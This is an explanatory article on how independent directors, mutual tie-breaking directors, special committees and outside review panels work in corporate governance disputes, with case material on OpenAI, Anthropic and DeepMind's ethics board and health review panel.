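# Independent directors and outside reviews in governance disputes at AI companies

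## What independent directors and outside reviews are

Companies use independent directors and outside reviews when the people who run them have a personal stake in a matter. An independent director is a board member with no job at the company and no tie to management or a large investor that would bias their vote, though legal definitions vary. An outside review is an investigation by people the company does not employ, usually a law firm. Both have figured in disputes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within a week. Founders, investors and staff can easily agree that someone independent should decide, but they find it harder to agree on whom that person should be independent of.

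### Boards, and who elects and removes them

A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a company. So many American corporations are incorporated in Delaware that its law supplies the usual rules. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a corporation's business under the direction of its board, which normally acts by a majority vote of the directors present. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders. The state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains that courts defer to directors' business judgment within those limits.

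The board also hires and fires the chief executive, and shareholders cannot do so themselves. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a company whose shareholders signed a document dismissing the chief executive. A court held the dismissal ineffective because only the board had that power.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove a director with or without cause. But if directors' terms end in different years, shareholders usually need cause. If one class of shares elects its own director, only that class can vote to remove the director without cause, so an investor with a reserved seat can keep its nominee on the board even if everyone else objects. Directors can outvote a colleague but cannot remove one. Mondaq's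 *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* summarises a 2010 case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, repeated this rule.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. In July 2026, the Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that the directors of such a company do not have to get the most money for shareholders, even when they approve a change of control, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

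This gives directors wide discretion, and the means of enforcing the public purpose are weak. Directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to help. A balancing decision meets their legal duties if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares (or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). The company must report its progress to shareholders every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. In the standard arrangement shareholders also elect the board, so investors can replace the directors responsible for the purpose.

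A nonprofit has no shareholders. Delaware law gives their role to "members", but a nonprofit may have no members apart from its directors, who then choose their own successors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes OpenAI's nonprofit directors as self-perpetuating in this way. No investor can vote them out, though Delaware and California still regulate the nonprofit. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which runs the business.

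### Independent of whom?

The best-known definition of an independent director comes from the stock exchanges. NYSE (2026), the New York Stock Exchange's manual for listed companies, requires most of them to have a majority of independent directors, but exempts those where one person or group holds more than half the votes. A director counts as independent only if the board, which judges its own members, finds that he or she has no "material relationship" with the company. Some ties rule a director out automatically, such as having worked for the company in the last three years, or having received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it, excluding fees for board work, in any twelve months of that period. Under the manual, the concern is independence from management, so even a very large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director.

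A partner in a fund that owns a fifth of a company could therefore count as independent. Such a director may be able to stand up to a chief executive but struggle to resist investors who want a product released sooner.

Delaware's statute applies a narrower test, to one decision at a time. A "disinterested director" is not a party to the transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. The same person can therefore qualify to vote on a merger but not to oversee an inquiry into a friend. Under the Delaware Code, being nominated by someone with an interest in the outcome is not in itself evidence of bias. So a professor with no shares or salary, recruited by the chief executive, could be formally independent of management and actually independent of investors, and still be a poor judge of that chief executive. An investor's nominee might be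 a better judge in that case. Directors also cannot easily review a decision they took part in. *Internal Investigations* (Markel and Fedner, 2022), a guide for practising lawyers, lists direct involvement among the common conflicts, along with a close relationship to someone involved.

A mutually acceptable director is one whose appointment needs the consent of both sides in a dispute. Venture-backed start-ups often give such a person the tie-breaking seat. Broughman models this practice as a bargaining game in *Independent Directors and Shared Board Control in Venture Finance*. Consent shows that neither side expects to lose every vote, but it does not prove that the director has no ties. Each side may have accepted someone it believes it can persuade. Staff and the public, whose consent was not required, may have no reason to share the two sides' confidence in the director.

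When some directors are too close to a matter, the board can hand it to a special committee of a few directors who are not involved in it. *Special Committees in Conflict Transactions* (O'Connor, Regner and Zimmerman, 2026) puts the average size at three members and advises that the disinterested directors choose them, rather than the person whose interests are at stake. Courts also ask whether the committee had the power to refuse a deal. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the court in *Drakes Landing* suggested the special committee's process would have survived a stricter test than the one the court applied.

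A board with too few independent directors to fill a committee may appoint new ones. Markel and Fedner say these new directors should expect to stay on after the investigation ends. Whoever picks them also picks the people who will supervise the investigators.

### How an outside review works

Markel and Fedner recommend a procedure that a real review may fall short of. The independent directors first set the mandate by passing a resolution that gives the reasons for the investigation, its scope, and whether the committee will decide the matter or only make recommendations. The people who draft the resolution have the first, and probably the best, chance to narrow the result. If the resolution covers only whether an executive broke the law, the reviewers need not examine whether the executive misled the board. Lawyers who come across other suspected misconduct should tell the committee, but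 the committee must go back to the board for wider authority.

Next, the committee hires a law firm. The firm should not be the company's regular counsel or have worked for the company recently. Its client should be the committee, not the company or the whole board, although the company pays the fees. The engagement letter restates the scope of the inquiry, which gives the committee another chance to narrow it. The committee directs the firm's work from then on.

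The lawyers then collect documents and interview witnesses. A well-drafted mandate lets the committee order the company to preserve records, obtain documents and interview any current employee. It can only ask former employees for an interview, since a private law firm has no power to compel them. This matters in a governance dispute, where the most important witnesses may already have resigned or lost their jobs. Management can also narrow the record if the committee's lawyers rely on documents that company counsel has already gathered. Markel and Fedner accept using those documents to save work, provided that the committee's lawyers check how company counsel chose them and ask for more where needed.

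Every interview begins with an Upjohn warning, named after a US Supreme Court case. The lawyers explain that they represent only the committee, and that the conversation is confidential but the committee controls that confidentiality and may later share what the witness said with others, including the government. An employee who is afraid of losing their job has some reason to be guarded after hearing this.

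Two legal protections keep the committee's work confidential. Attorney-client privilege covers communications between lawyers and their client for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material that lawyers prepare for expected litigation. The committee holds both and can lose them by sharing too much. In *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), a committee reported its results to directors involved in the matter under investigation, and to their lawyers. Troutman's *Delaware Court Holds Counsel Privileges Waived* (2008) explains that the court held the company had thereby waived the privilege. The law firm Skadden (2023) describes another case, in which lawyers lost protection for their interview notes by giving the government detailed oral summaries of the interviews. Sharing only high-level conclusions would not have had that effect. Committees therefore have a legitimate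 legal reason to disclose little, which also suits companies that don't want to explain their actions.

Concern about litigation also affects the form of the final report. A written report is harder to misremember or misquote, but opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain it. An oral report leaves less of a record. Markel and Fedner say that committees often compromise by showing slides while they speak. The report should go at least to the independent directors who have no conflict, and the committee decides whether anyone else on the board may hear it. In choosing the form and audience, the committee and its lawyers also determine how much detail anyone can check later.

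After the review, someone has to act on the findings. A committee with full authority can dismiss people, tighten controls or report misconduct to regulators. If the committee can only recommend, the full board decides, ideally without its conflicted members. Markel and Fedner advise writing the resolution so that the committee's findings don't need the board's approval. That stops directors from rewriting the findings, but they can still decline to follow the committee's advice.

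What to publish is a separate decision, which the company usually makes. It can release the whole report, a summary or a single sentence, and outsiders have little means of comparing the public version with the private one. The two can differ sharply, as in *Ryan v. Gifford*, where the company appeared to clear the directors in its public filing but implied the opposite in a more detailed private report to the Nasdaq exchange.

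### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Words like "independent" and "outside" do not settle how much a particular director or review is worth. The answers to five questions go further:

1. Who chooses the directors or reviewers?
2. Who can remove them?
3. What can they see?
4. Who reads their findings?
5. What happens if the company ignores them?

Good answers to the first two questions can conflict. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), a paper on advisory and oversight bodies at AI companies, argues that such a body is more independent if it appoints its own later members, because otherwise the company could steer it over time. Fried and Reiter see much the same feature as a danger. They define accountability to investors as the investors' power to replace directors, and they describe self-appointed guardians of a mission as "answerable to nobody but themselves". Both points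 seem right, since a body that nobody can remove is protected from the company but also from anyone with a fair complaint about its work.

Some committees can block a decision, while others can only advise the board. If the board ignores the advice, the consequences depend on whether a shareholder, regulator or court has the right to step in and enough information to know that it should.

### Why AI companies are a hard case

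OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors while committing themselves to a mission, that AI should benefit humanity, which may require them to earn less. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where people whom investors did not choose could override investors for a mission so sharply at odds with their interests. Most companies can measure success by profit, but nobody can measure such a mission that way, so a company cannot easily reward directors for serving it. The usual fear is that these directors will give way to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter add that they may instead do too much and harm both the investors and the mission. That conclusion rests on only three companies, and Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

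Pressure can also come from people with no vote. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the main threat at AI companies comes from "superstakeholders", who are suppliers and employees with large stakes in the company's future profits. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure wears down a company's social commitments. Their remedies move power from shareholders to the board or to a controlling owner, and the chapter argues that this shift doesn't address the threat from superstakeholders.

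AI companies depend to an unusual degree on their researchers and their suppliers of computing power. Training advanced models takes enormous computing power, which few firms can supply, and Microsoft was both OpenAI's supplier and its largest investor. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a rival can hire them as a group. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and it did so. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the staff had no vote, apart from a few executives who were also directors. The chapter nonetheless credits Microsoft and the workforce with getting him reinstated.

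## The tie-breaking director in venture-backed companies

The practice of appointing a mutually acceptable director comes from venture capital, where investors buy shares in young private companies. Investors usually hold preferred shares and founders common shares, and each group fills some of the board seats. They may disagree about whether to sell the company, when to list it on a stock exchange, or whether to replace a founder as chief executive. On a board of two founders and two investors, any of these disputes can end in a tie. Many start-ups therefore keep one more seat for a person both groups accept.

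### The model clause

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture investors, publishes model contracts that lawyers adapt to each deal. One is a voting agreement, in which shareholders promise to vote for the directors it provides for. The sample board in NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2025) has one seat each for an investor's nominee, the founders' nominee, the chief executive and a "Mutual Director". The Mutual Director must not be an affiliate of the company or of any investor, and is "designated by mutual agreement of the other then-seated members of the Board".

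"Affiliate" here means someone connected through control or a formal position, such as a partner in the investor's fund. An investor's old friend or a founder's former business partner could therefore count as unaffiliated. The main safeguard is that each of the other directors can veto the choice.

The older form, NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2020), lets the parties give that veto either to the other directors or to two groups of shareholders voting separately: the investors, and the founders and other major holders who still work for the company. A founder whom the board has dismissed drops out of the second group. Under either version, the chief executive holds a board seat only while in the job. Dismissing a founder can therefore also end that founder's say in choosing the tie-breaking director.

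Removal differs more sharply between the two forms. Under the 2020 default, everyone who had to consent to the appointment also had to consent to the removal. The 2025 form includes sample wording that lets a majority of the directors who agreed on the appointment remove the person. On a board with two founders and two investors, that takes three votes, so neither side can do it alone. On the form's sample board, however, the founders' nominee and the chief executive are two of the three directors who must agree on the appointment. They could remove the Mutual Director and then outvote the investor two to one until all three agreed on a successor.

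Small changes of wording can matter as much. The investors and founders of Westech Capital started from the NVCA form for a funding round of about $7.4 million, but for one seat they changed "the holders of a majority of the Shares" to "the majority of the holders". The new phrase can be read as counting people instead of shares, which would give a small shareholder the same vote as a large one. They also changed the terms for the independent seats. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Supreme Court Interprets Private Company Voting Agreement* describes the dispute over what they had agreed, which reached the Delaware Supreme Court.

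### The director as arbitrator

Broughman (2008), in *Independent Directors and Board Control in Venture Finance*, argues that founders and investors give an outsider the deciding vote to stop each side from exploiting the other after the investment.

The model has a founder with no money, a wealthy investor, and a later decision that they could not have settled in the original contract. The options are ordered so that each successive one raises the company's monetary return, *y*, and lowers the founder's private benefit, *b*, such as the satisfaction of staying in charge. The founder receives a share *π* of the monetary return and all of the private benefit, for a total of *πy* + *b*. The investor receives the rest of the monetary return, (1 − *π*)*y*. The option that maximises their combined payoff, *y* + *b*, lies between the founder's favourite and the investor's.

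A founder who controls the board gives up too much money for private benefit (*b*). The investor can pay the founder to choose the best option instead, but an investor who foresees this payment may refuse to invest. An investor who has control will invest but then ignores *b*, and the founder may not have enough money to pay for a better decision.

Broughman's third arrangement is a board of one founder, one investor and one independent director. The founder and the investor each propose an option, and the independent director must pick one without amending it. An extreme proposal loses to a more moderate one, so each side moves towards what it expects the director to prefer. Eventually both propose the same thing, so the director can shape the decision without having to break a tie. If the director weighs the two sides' payoffs equally, the proposal they settle on is the best joint option.

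The director need not be perfectly neutral. If the director leans towards the founder, the investor can still pay for a better decision. A lean towards the investor does more damage because the founder may not have the money to do the same. An unpredictable director can also leave both sides worse off. In Broughman's example, the options run from 0, the founder's favourite, to 1, the investor's, and the midpoint is best. The director's preference is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. The founder then proposes 1/4 and the investor 3/4, and each expects a payoff of 11/16, compared with 12/16 at the midpoint. Both sides therefore have reason to want someone whose views they already know.

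On this account, the director stays fair in the hope of future appointments, since either side can veto a candidate known for favouring the other. Broughman (2010) contrasts this role with that of independent directors at listed companies, who monitor management, and warns that stricter legal duties could undermine the director's role as arbitrator.

### How control changes as start-ups age

*Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) examines the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. Commercial databases often leave out executives who sit on boards, so Ewens and Malenko merged one such database, VentureSource, with Form D filings. Companies file this form with the US securities regulator when they raise private capital, and it lists their directors. Ewens and Malenko classified the remaining directors by hand. They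 counted directors as independent if they were not founders or employees and had no affiliation with any investor.

The typical board grew mainly by adding investors:

| Financing round | Companies | Average board size | Median executive seats | Median investor seats | Median independent seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7,780 | 3.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 4,915 | 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 2,794 | 5.3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
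| Fourth | 1,478 | 5.8 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

After the first funding round, founders and other executives controlled 48% of boards and investors controlled 20%. Neither side controlled the remaining 32%, which Ewens and Malenko call shared control. Shared control rose to 36% of boards after the second round. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards.

Ewens and Malenko followed individual companies from one financing year to the next. When executives lost control, the board moved to shared control 71% of the time. When control of a shared board changed, it passed to investors 85% of the time. Investors who had control kept it in 89% of cases. Shared control, with an independent director holding the tie-breaking seat, seems to be a stage on the way to investor control.

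Independent directors were also more common where disputes were more likely. If a first-round investor had an unusual record of replacing chief executives, the board was 7.5 percentage points more likely to have an independent director (the average was 37%). If an investor had backed the same founder or chief executive before, the board was three to four percentage points less likely to have an independent tie-breaker (the average was 18%). Both findings fit Broughman's theory, but they are correlations. The data cover board seats but not votes, so they cannot show how any of these directors settled a dispute.

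Bargaining power also matters, and founders who need less money can evidently keep more control of the board. After Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, many internet start-ups no longer had to buy their own hardware. In the industries most affected, executive control at the first large funding round rose by 6.7 points relative to other industries, and investor control fell by 7.3 points.

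Some of the figures suggest that there may be fewer neutral tie-breakers than there appear to be. The 18% average above refers to first-round boards, so many of the 32% under "shared control" at that stage were evenly split and had no independent director to break a tie. About 20% of independent directors in the first round, and 30% by the fourth, had a past professional connection to someone on the board, nearly always an investor. Counting those directors as allies of the people they knew would move 10% to 13% of the shared boards into investor control.

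The average independent director held only 1.16 board seats in the sample over a whole career. Ewens and Malenko take this as a sign that directors have little reason to please investors in the hope of another appointment. The low number also weakens Broughman's account of why independent directors would be fair, because a director who never seeks a second seat doesn't have to worry about being vetoed for one.

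### A sale or a gamble

Suppose investors put $40 million into a company for shares that return the greater of $40 million or 40% of the proceeds. The founders get the rest. A buyer then offers $70 million. The investors would take $40 million, since 40% of the price is only $28 million, and the founders would get $30 million. If the company carries on instead, it will end up worth either $200 million or nothing. At $200 million, the investors would get $80 million and the founders $120 million.

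The expected payoffs, in millions of dollars, depend on the chance of success:

| Choice | Investors | Founders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Carry on with a 30% chance | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Carry on with a 40% chance | 32 | 48 | 80 |

At both a 30% and a 40% chance of success, the investors want to sell and the founders want to carry on. A neutral director who maximises the total sells at 30% and carries on at 40%. A director who sides with the investors also sells at 40%, and one who sides with the founders also carries on at 30%. Either choice wastes $10 million. The founders prefer to carry on once the chance of success passes 25%, and the investors only once it passes 50%. Carrying on yields the higher total above 35%. Between 25% and 50% the two sides disagree, so the director's vote decides.

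The director also has to estimate the chance of success, and each side has a reason to skew its own estimate. A fair-minded director who accepts the founders' estimate of 40% when the true chance is 30% makes the same mistake as one who is biased toward them.

Sometimes one side can pay the other to agree. If the chance of success is 30%, the investors could give the founders an extra $7 million from the sale, and both would do better than if the company carried on. Ewens and Malenko cite earlier research by Broughman and Jesse Fried, which found that common shareholders were more likely to receive such a payment where investors did not control the board. If the chance is 40%, the founders have no cash to offer, but they could promise the investors $105 million of the $200 million. That promise is worth $42 million to investors who accept the 40% figure, but only $31.5 million to investors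 who believe 30%, who would still insist on selling.

### Disputes over safety or mission

The neutral director in this example has a clear task because both sides measure the outcome in dollars. Broughman's total also includes the founder's private benefit, but it still counts only the founder and the investor.

Suppose carrying on means releasing an AI model that could seriously harm people outside the company. At a 40% chance of success, carrying on is worth $10 million more than the sale, before counting that harm. A director who puts the expected harm to outsiders at $5 million should carry on, and one who puts it at $15 million should sell. Both are neutral between founders and investors. The board has no market price or long record of similar cases to show which of them is right, and another director may refuse to put a price on such a risk. A mission to benefit humanity raises the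 same difficulty, because there is no agreed total to maximise.

The two sides would still have reason to shape their proposals to suit the director, as in Broughman's model. But the result would reflect one person's view of how much safety or the mission is worth. Choosing the director would nearly decide the dispute, and each side would have good reason to reject a candidate it expected to disagree with.

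Founders and investors may also agree. If both expect to profit from the release, the independent director has no tie to break, and the people who would bear the harm have no board seat and no veto over who fills one.

A tie-breaking director can still help when the dispute is about a fact, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised, or when both sides could accept a compromise, such as delaying a release by three months. A tie-breaker is least useful when one side believes the company must not take a certain step on any terms.

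### When the two sides cannot agree on a name

If nobody can agree on a new tie-breaker, the 2020 NVCA form keeps the previous one in place, as long as that person is willing to serve and has not been removed. Otherwise the seat stays empty. An evenly split board cannot approve anything new, which helps whoever prefers things as they are. In the example above, the deadlock helps the founders, because the company cannot accept the $70 million offer without a majority. The investors' best response may be to refuse any further funding.

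The parties can keep bargaining, as they did over OpenAI's board in November 2023, or fight over board seats, as they did at Uber in 2017. They can also ask a court for help.

California law allows for something close to a court-appointed Mutual Director. Section 308 in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* lets a court appoint a "provisional director" when an even number of directors are equally divided and the deadlock endangers the business. Any director can apply, and so can shareholders with at least a third of the votes. The provisional director must be impartial and cannot be a shareholder or creditor of the company, or a close relative of another director or of the appointing judge. The appointee has a director's full powers until the deadlock ends, unless the court or the holders of a majority of the shares remove him or her sooner. A side with most of the votes could therefore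 dismiss a provisional director it disliked.

Shareholders who are too divided to elect a board have a separate route, but it requires a petition from holders of 50% of the votes. California Corporate & Securities Law's *A House Divided Without Provision For A Provisional Director* points to a possible gap when one faction is much larger than the other and the meeting still elects nobody. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5225* contains California's matching rule for deadlocked nonprofit boards. Only a director or members with a third of the votes can apply under that rule, so at a nonprofit with no members, only a director could apply.

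Delaware's usual remedy is a custodian, who has wider powers than a single extra director. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226* allows any shareholder to ask the Court of Chancery to appoint one if the directors are too divided to act, the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury, and the shareholders cannot break the deadlock themselves. Unlike in California, a director who holds no shares cannot apply. If the company is a charity without shares, the applicant must also send the request to Delaware's attorney general within a week. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 352* allows the court to appoint a provisional director instead, but only at a "close corporation", a small company that has chosen that legal status.

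Shareholders can deadlock even when a company has outside directors. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election* describes a family company with five outside directors and four family members on its board. The shareholders deadlocked over electing directors in 1998, and all five outside directors left during the following year. Two of the four siblings refused to attend the next shareholders' meeting, and the other two asked the court for a custodian.

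Richards, Layton & Finger's guide *Delaware Custodians* (2022) explains that anyone asking a Delaware court to appoint a custodian must generally show a deadlock that has lasted a significant time and that milder measures cannot resolve. Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014) reports that in December 2014 the Court of Chancery refused to appoint an interim custodian for TransPerfect, a translation company, although its two directors were deadlocked and so were its shareholders. After a trial the following year, the court ordered the sale of the company, which was solvent and quite profitable, according to Delaware Business Court Insider's *Chancery Orders Sale of Solvent Company to Resolve Board Deadlock* (2015).

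A process that takes months is of little use when staff may resign within days. It also favors one outcome, because under section 226 a custodian must continue the company's business unless the court orders otherwise. That default suits two owners who both want a profitable firm to survive, but it gives little guidance to a custodian at an AI company whose directors disagree about whether part of the business is too dangerous to continue.

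## Google and DeepMind: independent oversight that the owner could end

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for $600 million. The founders gave up their votes in the sale, and with them the power to force a deadlock. British company law lets the holders of a majority of the votes remove any director, so a DeepMind board could be independent of Google only as long as Google allowed it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. They wanted Google's money and computing power, but they also wanted a say in who would control AGI if they succeeded.

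### The ethics board promised in the sale

As part of its purchase of DeepMind, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of its AI, The Guardian reported in 2017. The public learned of the agreement from a leak to a news site. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed and cited it as a sign of the company's leadership on ethics. But DeepMind refused to say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

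The fullest account of the board's powers comes from unnamed sources in *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's March 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*. Hodson drew on 25 people, most of them anonymous. One, who was familiar with the sale, said the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The source said the contract put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board. A second source, close to both companies, said all three founders were on that board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

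If these sources are right, the board was partly independent of Google but not of DeepMind, since the founders would have been judging their own work. A contract would have protected the founders better than ordinary board seats, because Google could not cancel it by a shareholder vote. But the obvious party to enforce it was DeepMind, which Google owned. Hodson does not report who would decide that AGI had arrived. Until it did, the agreement apparently left DeepMind's other work under Google's control, which may explain why the founders kept asking for more.

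There is some evidence that the board met. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in *Book review*, describes a gathering at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The review identifies it as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind's plans. Both later backed OpenAI, which launched as a competitor in December 2015. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because DeepMind had invited the two men in good faith and they had then used what they heard. This is Hassabis's side of the quarrel, but people who understand AI well enough to question a laboratory's plans often have their own interests in the field. Musk and Hoffman could have competing interests even though neither worked for Google.

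### Years of talks about a separate structure

DeepMind's senior managers spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research. In late April 2021, they told staff that Google had called off the talks. The Wall Street Journal reported this the following month, citing people familiar with the matter. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes the opening of that report. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) says DeepMind's leaders proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use.

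The two options differed in who would control the company. In a partial spin-out, other investors would own some of the shares. If Google kept more than half the votes, it could still remove outside directors unless the charter or a contract protected them. A nonprofit would have no shareholders, so the choice of the first directors would matter a great deal, particularly if they chose their successors. If the founders picked all the outside directors, control would pass from Google to the founders.

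Neither structure would have made DeepMind financially self-sufficient. Hodson reports that in 2017 it billed other companies owned by Alphabet (Google's parent) £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million overall. Google therefore had an obvious reason to refuse, whatever its executives said in private. It would have had to keep paying for research it could no longer direct and justify that to its shareholders. Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians who answer to nobody also applies to Hassabis and his colleagues, who had strong views about AGI but had not been chosen by the public either.

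The founders argued that one company should not control a technology this powerful. They had no votes, but they had other leverage. Many researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, according to Hodson, and Google would rather keep them at arm's length than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's scientific successes brought Google good publicity. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who ran Alphabet, was sympathetic. As of early 2019, Google had not interfered much.

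All of this could weaken over time. Page stepped down in December 2019. The founders could leave more easily once they had collected the last of their money from the sale, but one source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed that payment by two years. Google could also wait, because it stayed in control for as long as there was no agreement.

DeepMind's founders were also seeking this protection after selling the company, when it was harder to obtain because their owner had to give up power it already had. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote the trust that elects most of its board into its company documents, and investors who bought shares afterwards did so on those terms.

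### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind accepted much more outside scrutiny in medicine, where it needed the trust of hospitals and patients. Its main health product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In October and November 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that it could test the app. The trust's original data agreement was with Google's British subsidiary. New Scientist reported on the arrangement in April 2016, and many people wanted to know why a Google-owned company had the records.

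DeepMind Health, the division responsible for Streams, had announced a panel of independent reviewers when it launched that February. Suleyman chose all nine members personally, according to the panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). None had worked with him before, and many had never met him. They were unpaid and elected their own chair, the former member of parliament Julian Huppert. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. When they spent £59,315 in the first year, DeepMind covered the difference.

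Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that the reviewers at DeepMind Health could see anything they asked for except confidential patient data. They signed no non-disclosure agreements and were free to talk to the press. Their only real obligation was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say in its contents. By contrast, a law firm working for a special committee may see a great deal and publish nothing.

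The reviewers used this freedom to hire a security firm, which examined the Streams app, its connections to other systems, the data centre and the way DeepMind wrote its software. The firm found eleven vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the reviewers published the findings. They also hired a lawyer to judge whether DeepMind had misused the Royal Free's records. In his opinion, DeepMind had acted as a "data processor", which handles data on another organisation's behalf, while the hospital remained the "data controller", which is responsible for deciding how to use the data. He found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence, but he thought it had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data.

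Under this opinion, any remaining legal problem was the hospital's, and the panel declined to comment further because it had no role in reviewing the hospital. The day before the panel's report came out, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with data protection law when it supplied the records. The panel's legal advice was consistent with that ruling, but a patient who wanted to know whether the transfer had been lawful would have learned this from the regulator, not the panel.

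DeepMind responded to criticism. After the Commissioner's ruling, it admitted that it had focused on doctors and nurses and underestimated the rules on patient data. The first report had criticised its efforts to involve the public. A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) drew on an outside expert's review and described a radical improvement in those efforts. DeepMind had also dealt with the security flaws and published its contracts with two more hospitals. But it had still not clearly explained its relationship with Google, a problem the panel had pointed out the year before.

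Several people familiar with the matter told Hodson that Mike Bracken, one of the reviewers, resigned in December 2017 because he feared that the panel was window-dressing. They said Bracken had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Huppert responded that the right to speak openly made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected. The reviewers could tell the public about a plan, which directors usually cannot do because they owe the company confidentiality. But the reviewers could not stop a plan, and they lacked the vote that directors have.

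The 2018 report also set out new terms of service. The reviewers had found that unpaid work favoured people whose employers would donate their time. They had considered asking a charitable foundation to pay them, so that the money would not come directly from DeepMind, but they preferred a fee from DeepMind and proposed £6,157 a year each. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, and DeepMind's Head of Applied AI, then Suleyman, would have the final say. DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything outside the annual report. The panel agreed to all these terms. The concessions were modest, and it is fair to give a company time to reply, but DeepMind now paid the reviewers and approved each new one.

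Many of DeepMind Health's promises went beyond what the law required. In the same report, the reviewers asked what would stop Alphabet from ordering it to break them, or a new chief executive from dropping them. The panel's own future depended on the answer. The reviewers urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet and to find ways of making its public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

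That was in June 2018. Five months later, Google announced that DeepMind Health would become part of a new division, Google Health. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services, and critics thought the merger broke that promise. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospital's consent and that Google could not use the records for its other products. It also said the merger was meant to combine the two companies' health work and put more resources behind it. Royal Free London told patients that the move would allow Streams to grow.

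The reviewers' work ended without a dismissal when the unit they reviewed ceased to exist. Its researchers went back to the main laboratory, and the Streams team went to Google. Huppert writes that neither group has used an equivalent approach since. He also describes a drawback of the panel's freedom to publish. Because the reviewers had signed no confidentiality agreements, DeepMind could not tell them about matters at the level of Alphabet. They could see nearly everything else, but this restriction presumably covered plans for the merger that ended their work.

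### Google's council of 2019

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an outside group to advise on AI across the company. It was to have eight members and meet four times that year. Its topics included military uses of AI, its usefulness to authoritarian states and algorithms that produce unequal results, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019). Google closed the council just over a week after announcing it.

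The dispute was over the council's members. Google had invited academics such as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, but also Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than two thousand employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and her organisation's positions on immigration and climate change. The appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, reopened the argument over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that staff protests had pushed Google into giving up less than a year earlier. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew from the council.

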